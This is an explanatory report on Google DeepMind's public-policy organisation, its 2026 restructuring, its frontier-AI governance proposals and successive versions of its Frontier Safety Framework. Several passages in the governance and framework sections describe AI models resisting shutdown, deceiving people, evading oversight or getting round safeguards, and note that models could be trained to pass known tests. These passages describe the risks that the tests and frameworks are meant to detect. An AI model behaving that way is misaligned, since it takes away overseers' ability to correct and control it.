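# Google DeepMind's public policy team and its work on frontier AI governance

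## Who makes AI policy at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, the AI systems behind Google's chatbot and a growing share of its other products. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as DeepMind. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that many people at the time thought of AGI as "a farfetched science fiction technology". Google bought the company in 2014. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and gave the combined unit its present name.

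Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few companies build these models, so governments that want to regulate them depend heavily on those companies for information, and each company employs policy staff to talk to governments. At Google DeepMind, these staff brief ministers and officials, attend international AI summits and deal with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. They also develop the company's positions on what laws and technical standards should contain.

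Google also has an organisation called Global Affairs, led by Kent Walker, which handles policy, lobbying and legal matters for the whole company, from search to cloud computing. How separate DeepMind's policy and safety staff are from Global Affairs has changed several times, most recently in September 2026.

### Posts and remits in mid-2026

Tom Lue had the broadest responsibilities. According to *Tom Lue*, an undated Stanford biography, Lue is Google DeepMind's Vice President of Frontier AI Global Affairs and oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. Lue was previously DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance. Before joining Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lue was acting and deputy general counsel of the US Office of Management and Budget and a Justice Department lawyer dealing with national security and new technology.

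Owen Larter, who came from Microsoft, ran frontier policy and public affairs. His staff offer governments help as well as lobbying them on bills. In *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, Frazier and Larter (2026) discussed international coordination after a US–China summit, DeepMind's partnerships with national governments, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models. That episode appeared in June 2026. *Owen Larter of Google DeepMind*, an interview from February 2026, covered an agreement with the Indian government. Under it, DeepMind would help an Indian research foundation use DeepMind's scientific models, and would give IIT Bombay, an engineering university, $50,000 to process health policy documents in Indian languages with Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models. An earlier head of policy was Nicklas Lundblad, who had previously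 run Google's public policy work in Europe.

Allan Dafoe's group, Frontier Safety and Governance, studies which dangers advanced models might pose and what rules or institutions could contain them. Dafoe is a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and joined DeepMind in 2021. Some of the group's researchers come from government. One of them, Lucy Lim, worked in the office of NATO's chief scientist and in the British civil service before joining, according to INSA's profile of her.

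Helen King led AI responsibility, a team of about 90 people by August 2026. The team tests Google's models for severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and studies how chatbots affect their users. The severe risks also fall under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published rules for detecting and handling them.

The governance researchers sat under the same executive as the lawyers and the people who put Google's case to governments, which matters for reading anything DeepMind publishes on governance. This isn't evidence that anyone altered a paper, and it meant good ideas could reach the lawyers and policy staff quickly. But DeepMind's governance research was never as independent of the company's interests as a university group's would be. Lue's title also uses the name of Walker's organisation. The biography doesn't say whether the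 title dates from before August 2026, but if it does, the two policy operations were already close before the reorganisation.

### From research to a speech or a filing

Papers by Dafoe's researchers are public, as are Hassabis's speeches and the documents Google files with governments. The work of turning research into those speeches and filings happens inside the company, out of public view, and the best evidence about it comes from recruitment.

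On 15 May 2026 Google advertised a London job, *Executive Policy Engagement Manager, DeepMind* (2026). Applicants needed seven years in public policy, government affairs or executive engagement. They also needed experience of drafting briefings, speeches or policy positions for top executives or senior officials, and of dealing with regulators and diplomats in several countries. Two weeks later Google advertised a more senior post, *Executive Policy Engagement Lead, DeepMind* (2026), which required ten years' experience, including advising executives or government leaders on their dealings with the outside world. Google preferred applicants for this post who had already analysed, drafted or influenced AI policy.

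Preparing DeepMind's executives for their political work is a specialised job done by policy staff. Google was still advertising for it under DeepMind's name at the end of May. The adverts contain much less information about the earlier step, in which policy staff choose which research findings to take up.

Hassabis's own advocacy is the most visible part of the company's policy work. In the summer of 2026 he proposed a US-led self-regulatory body for the AI industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which sets and enforces rules for American securities brokers. He had already discussed the idea with politicians in several countries, according to 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Who first drafted the proposal, and how much of it came from the governance researchers,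 is not public.

Because that middle step is hidden, it is safest to treat research papers, speeches and formal submissions separately. A research paper expresses the views of the people who signed it. Politicians take Hassabis's speeches very seriously, but the speeches don't commit Google's lobbyists to anything. A filing or formal consultation response states the company's position, and Google can be held to it.

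### How much independence DeepMind had

DeepMind's founders tried from the start to keep some control over how Google used their technology. Google agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of the 2014 sale, but neither company ever published its members' names. The sale may have carried a further condition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, told The Verge in August 2026 that Google had agreed not to sell DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

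The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, such as one that non-profits use. They argued that no single corporation should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021. The Wall Street Journal revealed the failure that May, and a Verge article, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, described it as part of a long history of tension between the two companies.

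DeepMind had meanwhile given a more specific assurance about medical records. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust, gave it the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. DeepMind told the public that it would never link the records to Google's products or accounts, and appointed a panel of outside reviewers. In 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner found that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said that the hospitals would still control the data. Critics replied that patients had been promised a separation from Google, and that the move had ended it. The data may well have been as safe afterwards as before, but the episode is a reason for caution about any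 assurance that depends on a team's place in the company, because Google can move the team.

The integration sped up after that. In February 2023 Alphabet stopped reporting DeepMind under "Other Bets", its category for ventures with less immediate effect on the business, and began counting it among corporate costs. The merger with Google Brain followed in April, and Fortune (2023) interpreted both changes as a sign of tighter integration with the rest of Alphabet.

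### The change of leadership in August 2026

By the summer of 2026, Google's main worry about DeepMind was commercial. Its newest flagship Gemini model was months late and was worse at coding than competing models. Cai (2026) linked the reorganisation to Google's effort to regain the lead in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged the lab to move faster in an address to hundreds of employees.

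On 5 August Google published two messages to staff. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, explained that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Nobody inherited Hassabis's title of chief executive.

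Pichai described Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. The list did not include policy or responsibility work. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu put the Gemini roadmap first and told staff that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity".

Hassabis wrote that he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Bloomberg's sources, as 赵 relayed them, said he wanted to help lead the design of a future framework for regulating AI. His biographer Sebastian Mallaby thought the announcement only formalized an existing arrangement, in which Hassabis had been acting as a kind of AI statesman for some time while Kavukcuoglu ran the research. Cai's sources support this, dating Kavukcuoglu's control of model development to more than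 a year earlier.

The new arrangement separates running the lab from making DeepMind's case to heads of government, even if little changed in practice. Until August, Hassabis did both, and could in principle order the lab to do what he was recommending to everyone else. He now advises as chair, while Kavukcuoglu decides what the lab builds and answers to Pichai for it.

The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of the whole unit that day-to-day work would stay the same. They also said that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate reporting lines, according to two of Cai's sources. Engineers told Nolan (2026), for the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google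 spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Both accounts can be true, because a promise of research autonomy doesn't cover teams that do no research or that leave the lab.

### Moving the safety testers into Global Affairs

The most contested transfer became public in late August, when Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal email she had seen, which announced that the AI responsibility team would join Global Affairs in early September. Later accounts, including Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, summarise Woo's report and don't independently confirm it. But the Journal had also seen discussions on internal message boards, and Google responded to the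 story without denying the move.

Staff made two objections. The first was about the team's independence, because it would now belong to the division that lobbies for Google. If its testers found that a new model gave real help to someone planning a chemical attack, the finding would be awkward for colleagues who were telling lawmakers that the company had its risks under control. Under the new structure, both groups answer to the same management.

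The second objection was that, from outside the lab, staff would see less of the Gemini developers' work and ask the wrong questions. I expect this objection to matter more from day to day if it proves right. Testers need to know what the developers are working on to decide what to look for. For example, a model that has just learned to operate a computer by itself calls for different tests from one that only answers questions. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported the same worry about cybersecurity threats in new models. Some employees felt strongly enough to request transfers to research groups staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

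According to a Journal report quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that putting the responsibility teams nearer to one another was "strengthening their ability to inform safety". This has some merit, since scattered teams can duplicate work or miss problems that fall between them. But it doesn't address the concern about access, because being closer to other responsibility teams doesn't help if the team is further from the developers.

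In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research, a separate division, into DeepMind. It wrote in *Building for our AI future* that they should be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had also recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, so even then it did not think all such work belonged in the lab. Its staff made nearly the same argument for closeness when they opposed the 2026 move, though the teams may not have been the same people.

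Keeping testers inside the lab also has a drawback, because it puts them under managers whose main task is to release models. In August 2026 those managers were late and under pressure to speed up. Google could have argued that moving the testers out from under those managers would make them freer to report bad news, but it did not do so in its published statement. Global Affairs would also be an odd place to put a team whose main need was independence.

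Google previously had an internal oversight group in global affairs, the Responsible Innovation team, which worked from a compliance office and checked projects against the company's AI principles. By January 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. The comparison is limited because that team reviewed projects and did not test models for weapons risks.

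Google has not published the facts needed to judge whether the 2026 move has weakened the testing. The main ones are how early the team now sees a new model and whether anyone in Global Affairs can withhold or soften the team's results.

It is also unclear where the policy staff now sit. Walker heads Global Affairs, Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind and Hassabis chairs it. Policy is nontechnical work, so Larter's group may well have been among the teams that staff heard about on 6 August, but Cai's sources did not list the teams. The latest firm date for Larter in the frontier policy post is June 2026, and Lue's biography is undated.

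## The governance proposals, from research papers to a standards body

Many of the ideas in Hassabis's 2026 proposal had appeared in research papers three years earlier. Between May and November 2023, Google DeepMind staff helped write four papers on how to test, classify and govern the most capable AI models. Some of their recommendations went well beyond Google's advice to the US government that year.

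### Four papers from 2023

In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) distinguished whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as exploiting software flaws or helping to build a weapon, from whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The paper used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten of the 21 authors, including Dafoe, worked at DeepMind.

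"Model evaluation for extreme risks" argued that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm in the wrong hands. The developer should then release it only with very strong controls against misuse and strong evidence that it behaves as intended. Worrying test results should also lead the developer to delay or pause training. The paper recommended that outside auditors work alongside the developer's own testers, and suggested keeping some tests secret because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. It also suggested that policymakers make external audits compulsory for highly capable models, and advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

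In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that regulators needed a process for setting safety standards, a way to see what companies were building, and a way to make them comply. Compulsory reporting and whistleblower protection could give regulators that information. For compliance, they considered fines and, for the riskiest models, requiring a government licence to release or even develop them. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. The paper should not be treated as DeepMind's position. Only two of its 24 authors, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho, worked there, and according to a note in the paper, authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.

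Ho and Barnhart also worked with Dafoe and eight outside authors on a paper about international bodies. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Its difficulties would be politics and a shortage of research to assess.
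- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards and perhaps monitor compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would have to persuade countries to join and keep its standards up to date.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would help poorer countries use advanced AI, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. Some of the technology it spread could also be dangerous.
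- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN. It might not get enough access to companies' models, and could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

Hassabis used the same comparisons in October 2023, when he told the Guardian that the world should start with something like the IPCC and later add equivalents of CERN and the IAEA.

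The fourth paper, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), came entirely from Google DeepMind. It proposes a common scale for progress towards AGI, similar to the one for self-driving cars. Its grid rates systems by how well they perform compared with people, and by whether they do so on a narrow task or across a wide range of mental tasks. The version below uses the later name for level 4, which Morris and colleagues first called "Virtuoso".

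| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
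| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so a chatbot that writes good short essays but is unreliable on facts stays at level 1. A regulator could attach different rules to different levels, but would need tests to show which level a model has reached, and the 2023 paper did not supply them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, still found that existing benchmarks did not cover the full range of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

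### Google's advice to Washington in 2023

In June 2023 Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement in response to a Commerce Department request for comments on AI accountability. A central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would give technical guidance to each industry's existing regulators. Google preferred this to "a 'Department of AI'", according to its filing, quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government AI czar* (2023). OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a new national agency to license developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*.

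Walker's reason was that AI would affect many industries, and each needed regulators who understood it. But he said licensing large models was worth exploring, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), which cited the Washington Post.

Hub-and-spoke works well for an AI system that reads X-rays or approves loans, because a health or banking regulator already knows what can go wrong. It works less well for a general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack regardless of what its developer sells it for. Shevlane and colleagues had made this point a month earlier, writing that a sufficiently dangerous model could pose risks even in fields that seem safe.

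### The white paper of June 2026

Three years later, Google asked for a new body to cover only the most capable models, and still preferred existing law for everything else. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper that Walker announced on 25 June, proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. The industry would fund it, and a federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would oversee it. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board. Google's precedents for it include FINRA and the private body that sets reliability rules for North American electricity grids.

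A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggested initially defining such models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations. It acknowledged that training computation is a poor guide to risk and wanted NIST or FARO to promptly replace this criterion with a measure of a model's capabilities, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

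At first, FARO would mainly check procedures. Each company would publish its own safety framework, and an independent auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would also attest to FARO that it had kept to the framework and done appropriate testing. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once FARO had standards to apply.

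The plan would protect companies by having auditors work from a predefined set of documents, letting companies respond to findings before a report became final, and keeping the final reports confidential. Walker (2026) called the audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, but the white paper compares FARO to organisations whose rules bind their members, so it is unclear how much choice a company would have.

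Google also wanted developers to give the US government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas sensitive for national security. According to the white paper, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 had already outlined such access. 杨 described the order in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查* as a light-touch, voluntary review scheme that AI companies would help set up. FARO would add common standards and annual audits.

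### Hassabis's standards body

Less than three weeks later, on 14 July, Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a US standards body, also modeled on FINRA, that would test the models themselves.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Weaker models, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to vet key staff, fund safety research, and publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

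Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help where national security was involved. The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace any that had become too easy. Labs would help design the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret, as Shevlane and colleagues had suggested in 2023.

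Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before its developer could deploy the model in the US. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs. Industry would probably provide most of the body's funding, because it would need expensive experts and computing power.

Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that the body should ideally be operating before the end of the year, and that he was hearing positive things from the Trump administration. The previous month, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

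| | Google's white paper | Hassabis's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Training computation at first, then abilities | Benchmark results from the start |
| Before release | Company attests that it followed its own framework | Body tests the model, for up to 30 days |
| Later stage | Independent auditors may examine models | Models must pass before US deployment |
| Slowdown | No provision | Body can coordinate one |

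Hassabis asked for more than Google did on most of these points, but his essay is less official. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, republished it with a notice that the platform's essays do not represent Google's official view. The platform publishes work by DeepMind's safety researchers too, including an essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan on keeping models' written reasoning readable. Hassabis wants the standards body to check for this readability. DeepMind's policy staff also write for a newsletter called AI Policy Perspectives.

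### A model due for release on day 30

Suppose an American lab gives a frontier model to Hassabis's standards body 30 days before its planned release. Twelve days later, the testers find that the model can break into a common type of hospital software without human help.

If the body found a problem during the voluntary phase, it would tell the lab, which could fix it, postpone the release or go ahead on day 30 anyway. The lab could also give the testers only three days with the model, because Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gave the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment.

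If the model failed in the mandatory phase, the lab would have to strengthen the safeguards and resubmit the model, and could not release it in the US until it passed. Hassabis does not explain how long a second review could take, or whether the lab could release the model if the first review was unfinished on day 30. His rule covers only deployment in the US, so the lab's own engineers could apparently use the model throughout. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that even internal use of a highly capable model might need testing first.

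Under Google's plan, the lab would attest before day 30 that it had followed its own framework. The annual audit might take place months later, and the auditor would check the lab's procedures without running the model. The government might still find the hospital problem if it had early access.

Now suppose a Chinese lab posts a model of the same ability online on day 30, with weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download. Hassabis says his framework could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. In the voluntary phase, the Chinese lab could ignore it. In the mandatory phase, the US could probably stop American cloud companies from offering the model, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading it from a server abroad. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models within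 18 months, beyond any government's control. Kahn pointed out another gap, which is that a foreign government could build a model for its own military and never need access to the US market.

### Objections to the design

Funding drew the most criticism. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compared industry funding to the way companies paid the agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn cited a study by the consultancy SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 should have been labeled.

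Walker responded to this worry in July on the *Scaling Laws* podcast. He called it the right question and said FARO should learn from existing bodies about board composition and incentives, but he offered no specific safeguard. He argued for industry funding because it would pay computer scientists market salaries. Hassabis more concretely proposed a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

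An independent majority would help, but it would not stop companies from threatening to cut the budget. Nguyen and colleagues proposed that only non-industry money should pay for writing the safety standards, while companies fund shared testing equipment instead. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, proposed that the law should require the funding and an independent party should administer it. Either approach would protect the standards body better than the current proposals do.

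Nguyen and colleagues also worried that labs now decide, release by release, what outside evaluators may see. They wanted multiyear agreements that tied companies' funding to access, including to systems used only inside the company. Hassabis's mandatory phase would solve much of this problem for models on sale in the US, but he set no date for it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Google's plan is weaker on access, because an auditor who sees only predefined documents may miss whatever the company failed to record.

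Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Hassabis would start with a private body that could block releases only after its tests had been shown to work.

It may take a long time to show that those tests work. Nguyen and colleagues argued that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models. They said that benchmarks become too easy, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a system can change after it is tested. Hassabis's regular updates and secret tests address some of these problems. But his system would become mandatory only after the testing was shown to work, so weak measurement could keep it voluntary for years. He did not specify who would decide that the tests were ready.

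Nguyen and colleagues preferred to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result. Their approach is closer to Google's procedural audits, though an audit against a company's own framework cannot be more demanding than that framework.

Gondwe, a journalism scholar at the University of Alabama, objected to how Google divided AI's harms. The white paper proposes a new regulator for cyberattacks and biological weapons and leaves most other problems to existing law. Gondwe argued that existing law requires a specific act and an identifiable victim, while some AI harms build up gradually. For example, a local newspaper might lose readers because chatbots summarise its reporting, without any chatbot clearly copying an article. Walker had defended the division on the podcast a week before Gondwe's article appeared, saying that existing laws provide a foundation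 for problems such as child safety and need only updating.

There is a good practical case for separate institutions, because testing for biological weapons and protecting newspapers require different expertise. Gondwe's criticism is stronger when applied to other countries. Google hopes they will automatically accept models that FARO has verified, which would mean accepting an American judgment about which dangers matter. Walker said on the podcast that international talks could proceed in parallel and that FARO would be rooted in existing international standards bodies. That would give other countries some influence, though less than they would have if they helped design FARO from the start.

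### The White House response

Several rivals, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, publicly praised Hassabis's essay. Three days after it appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. According to 杨's summary, the industry would fund the body, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, would supervise it. Claims Journal also ran the report, under the title *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

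Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed setting one up themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. By early December 2026, the White House had not publicly announced a new body, and Hassabis's end-of-year target looked unlikely to be met.

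When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis backed him, Axios later reported. Hassabis's July plan would have had the standards body coordinate a slowdown, but that body did not exist. By September he no longer ran the lab from day to day, so his support did not commit the lab to slowing down.

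## Voluntary safety promises and how they have been kept

Until a standards body exists, outsiders have to judge Google's testing largely against the company's own voluntary promises. Google made the main ones in 2023 and 2024, and some are much more exact than others.

### What Google promised

In July 2023 Google and six other companies made eight commitments to the White House. They agreed to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, study AI's risks to society, build AI that helped with problems such as disease, and "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports would include the results of tests for dangerous abilities when these could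 be published responsibly. Models were within scope if they were more powerful than the best then available. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

The same month, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which develops good practice, supports safety research and helps companies share information. The forum cannot enforce the commitments.

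Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked companies to describe their safety policies. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) mostly covered what the company already did and ideas it was "exploring". Under the most ambitious idea, staff would assign each frontier model to a risk category before training it, based on its expected performance. They would check during training that the model was not far exceeding the forecast, and after training an expert committee would decide whether to relax any safeguards. Google DeepMind also repeated Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that pledge in 2025.

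Google and 15 other companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies would assess risks before deployment and tell the public how they were carrying out these promises. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to an extent that the benefit to society did not justify.

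Of its voluntary promises, Google has most clearly kept the one about labelling AI-generated content. In August 2023 Google DeepMind launched SynthID, which watermarks images by changing their pixels in a pattern that software can detect but people cannot see. Google later extended it to sound, video and text. For text, SynthID slightly shifts the odds of a model choosing each word. The detector only recognises content from Google's models and from others that adopt SynthID, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person made something.

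### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework days before the Seoul summit and has revised it several times. The latest version it listed in summer 2026 was *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026.

Staff first work out how a model could cause severe harm. They then define a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. Each level has a recommended degree of protection against theft of the model's weights, on a scale from the research institute RAND.

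| Risk | Critical capability level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe expected harm | 2+ |
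| AI research: acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition to the RAND scale, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Version 3.1 also introduced two tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model that understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would seriously undermine human control.

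Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as giving a few trusted testers access. A later version needs a new assessment only if it is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier judgment that the model was safe enough.

The tests, called early warning evaluations, have an alert threshold set somewhat below each critical capability level, because a model might otherwise reach that level before the next round of testing. When a model crosses the threshold, staff and outside experts examine how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response, which usually means stronger safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro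 crossed the threshold for cyberattacks in early 2026 without reaching the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced its risks to an acceptable level. The "appropriate governance function" must accept this argument before release. Version 3.1 doesn't name that body, but Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. For misuse risks, the required deployment safeguards apply only to releases outside Google, but for AI research and misalignment risks they also apply to high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research.

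When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider what other companies have released. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Gemini may add little danger. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company followed the same rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for all. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, in which companies agreed to decide in advance what risk they would not tolerate.

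Google DeepMind says it "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, which is a weaker commitment than a duty to report.

### What the revisions changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company aimed to test its models each time their effective training computation grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that level unprotected.

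Version 2.0 came out in February 2025, just before the Seoul deadline. It added the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control, and recommended security levels for particular capabilities. In September 2025, version 3.0 added harmful manipulation and extended the safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment.

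In version 3.1, besides adding the tracked levels, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for the three misuse risks to level 2+ and combined AI research and misalignment into one category. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews, with no named decision-maker. The article also noted that the company still relied on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

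Version 3.1 is less precise than the original in some respects, with no fixed testing interval, no separate autonomy category and no explicit passage about pausing development. The old interval was crude, since a model can improve a great deal without a sixfold increase in computation, and checking for new abilities may catch more. But an outsider with the computation figures could have checked whether Google DeepMind had tested on schedule. The company now judges for itself whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need testing.

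### The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being. It gave access only to selected users, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. In October it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long.

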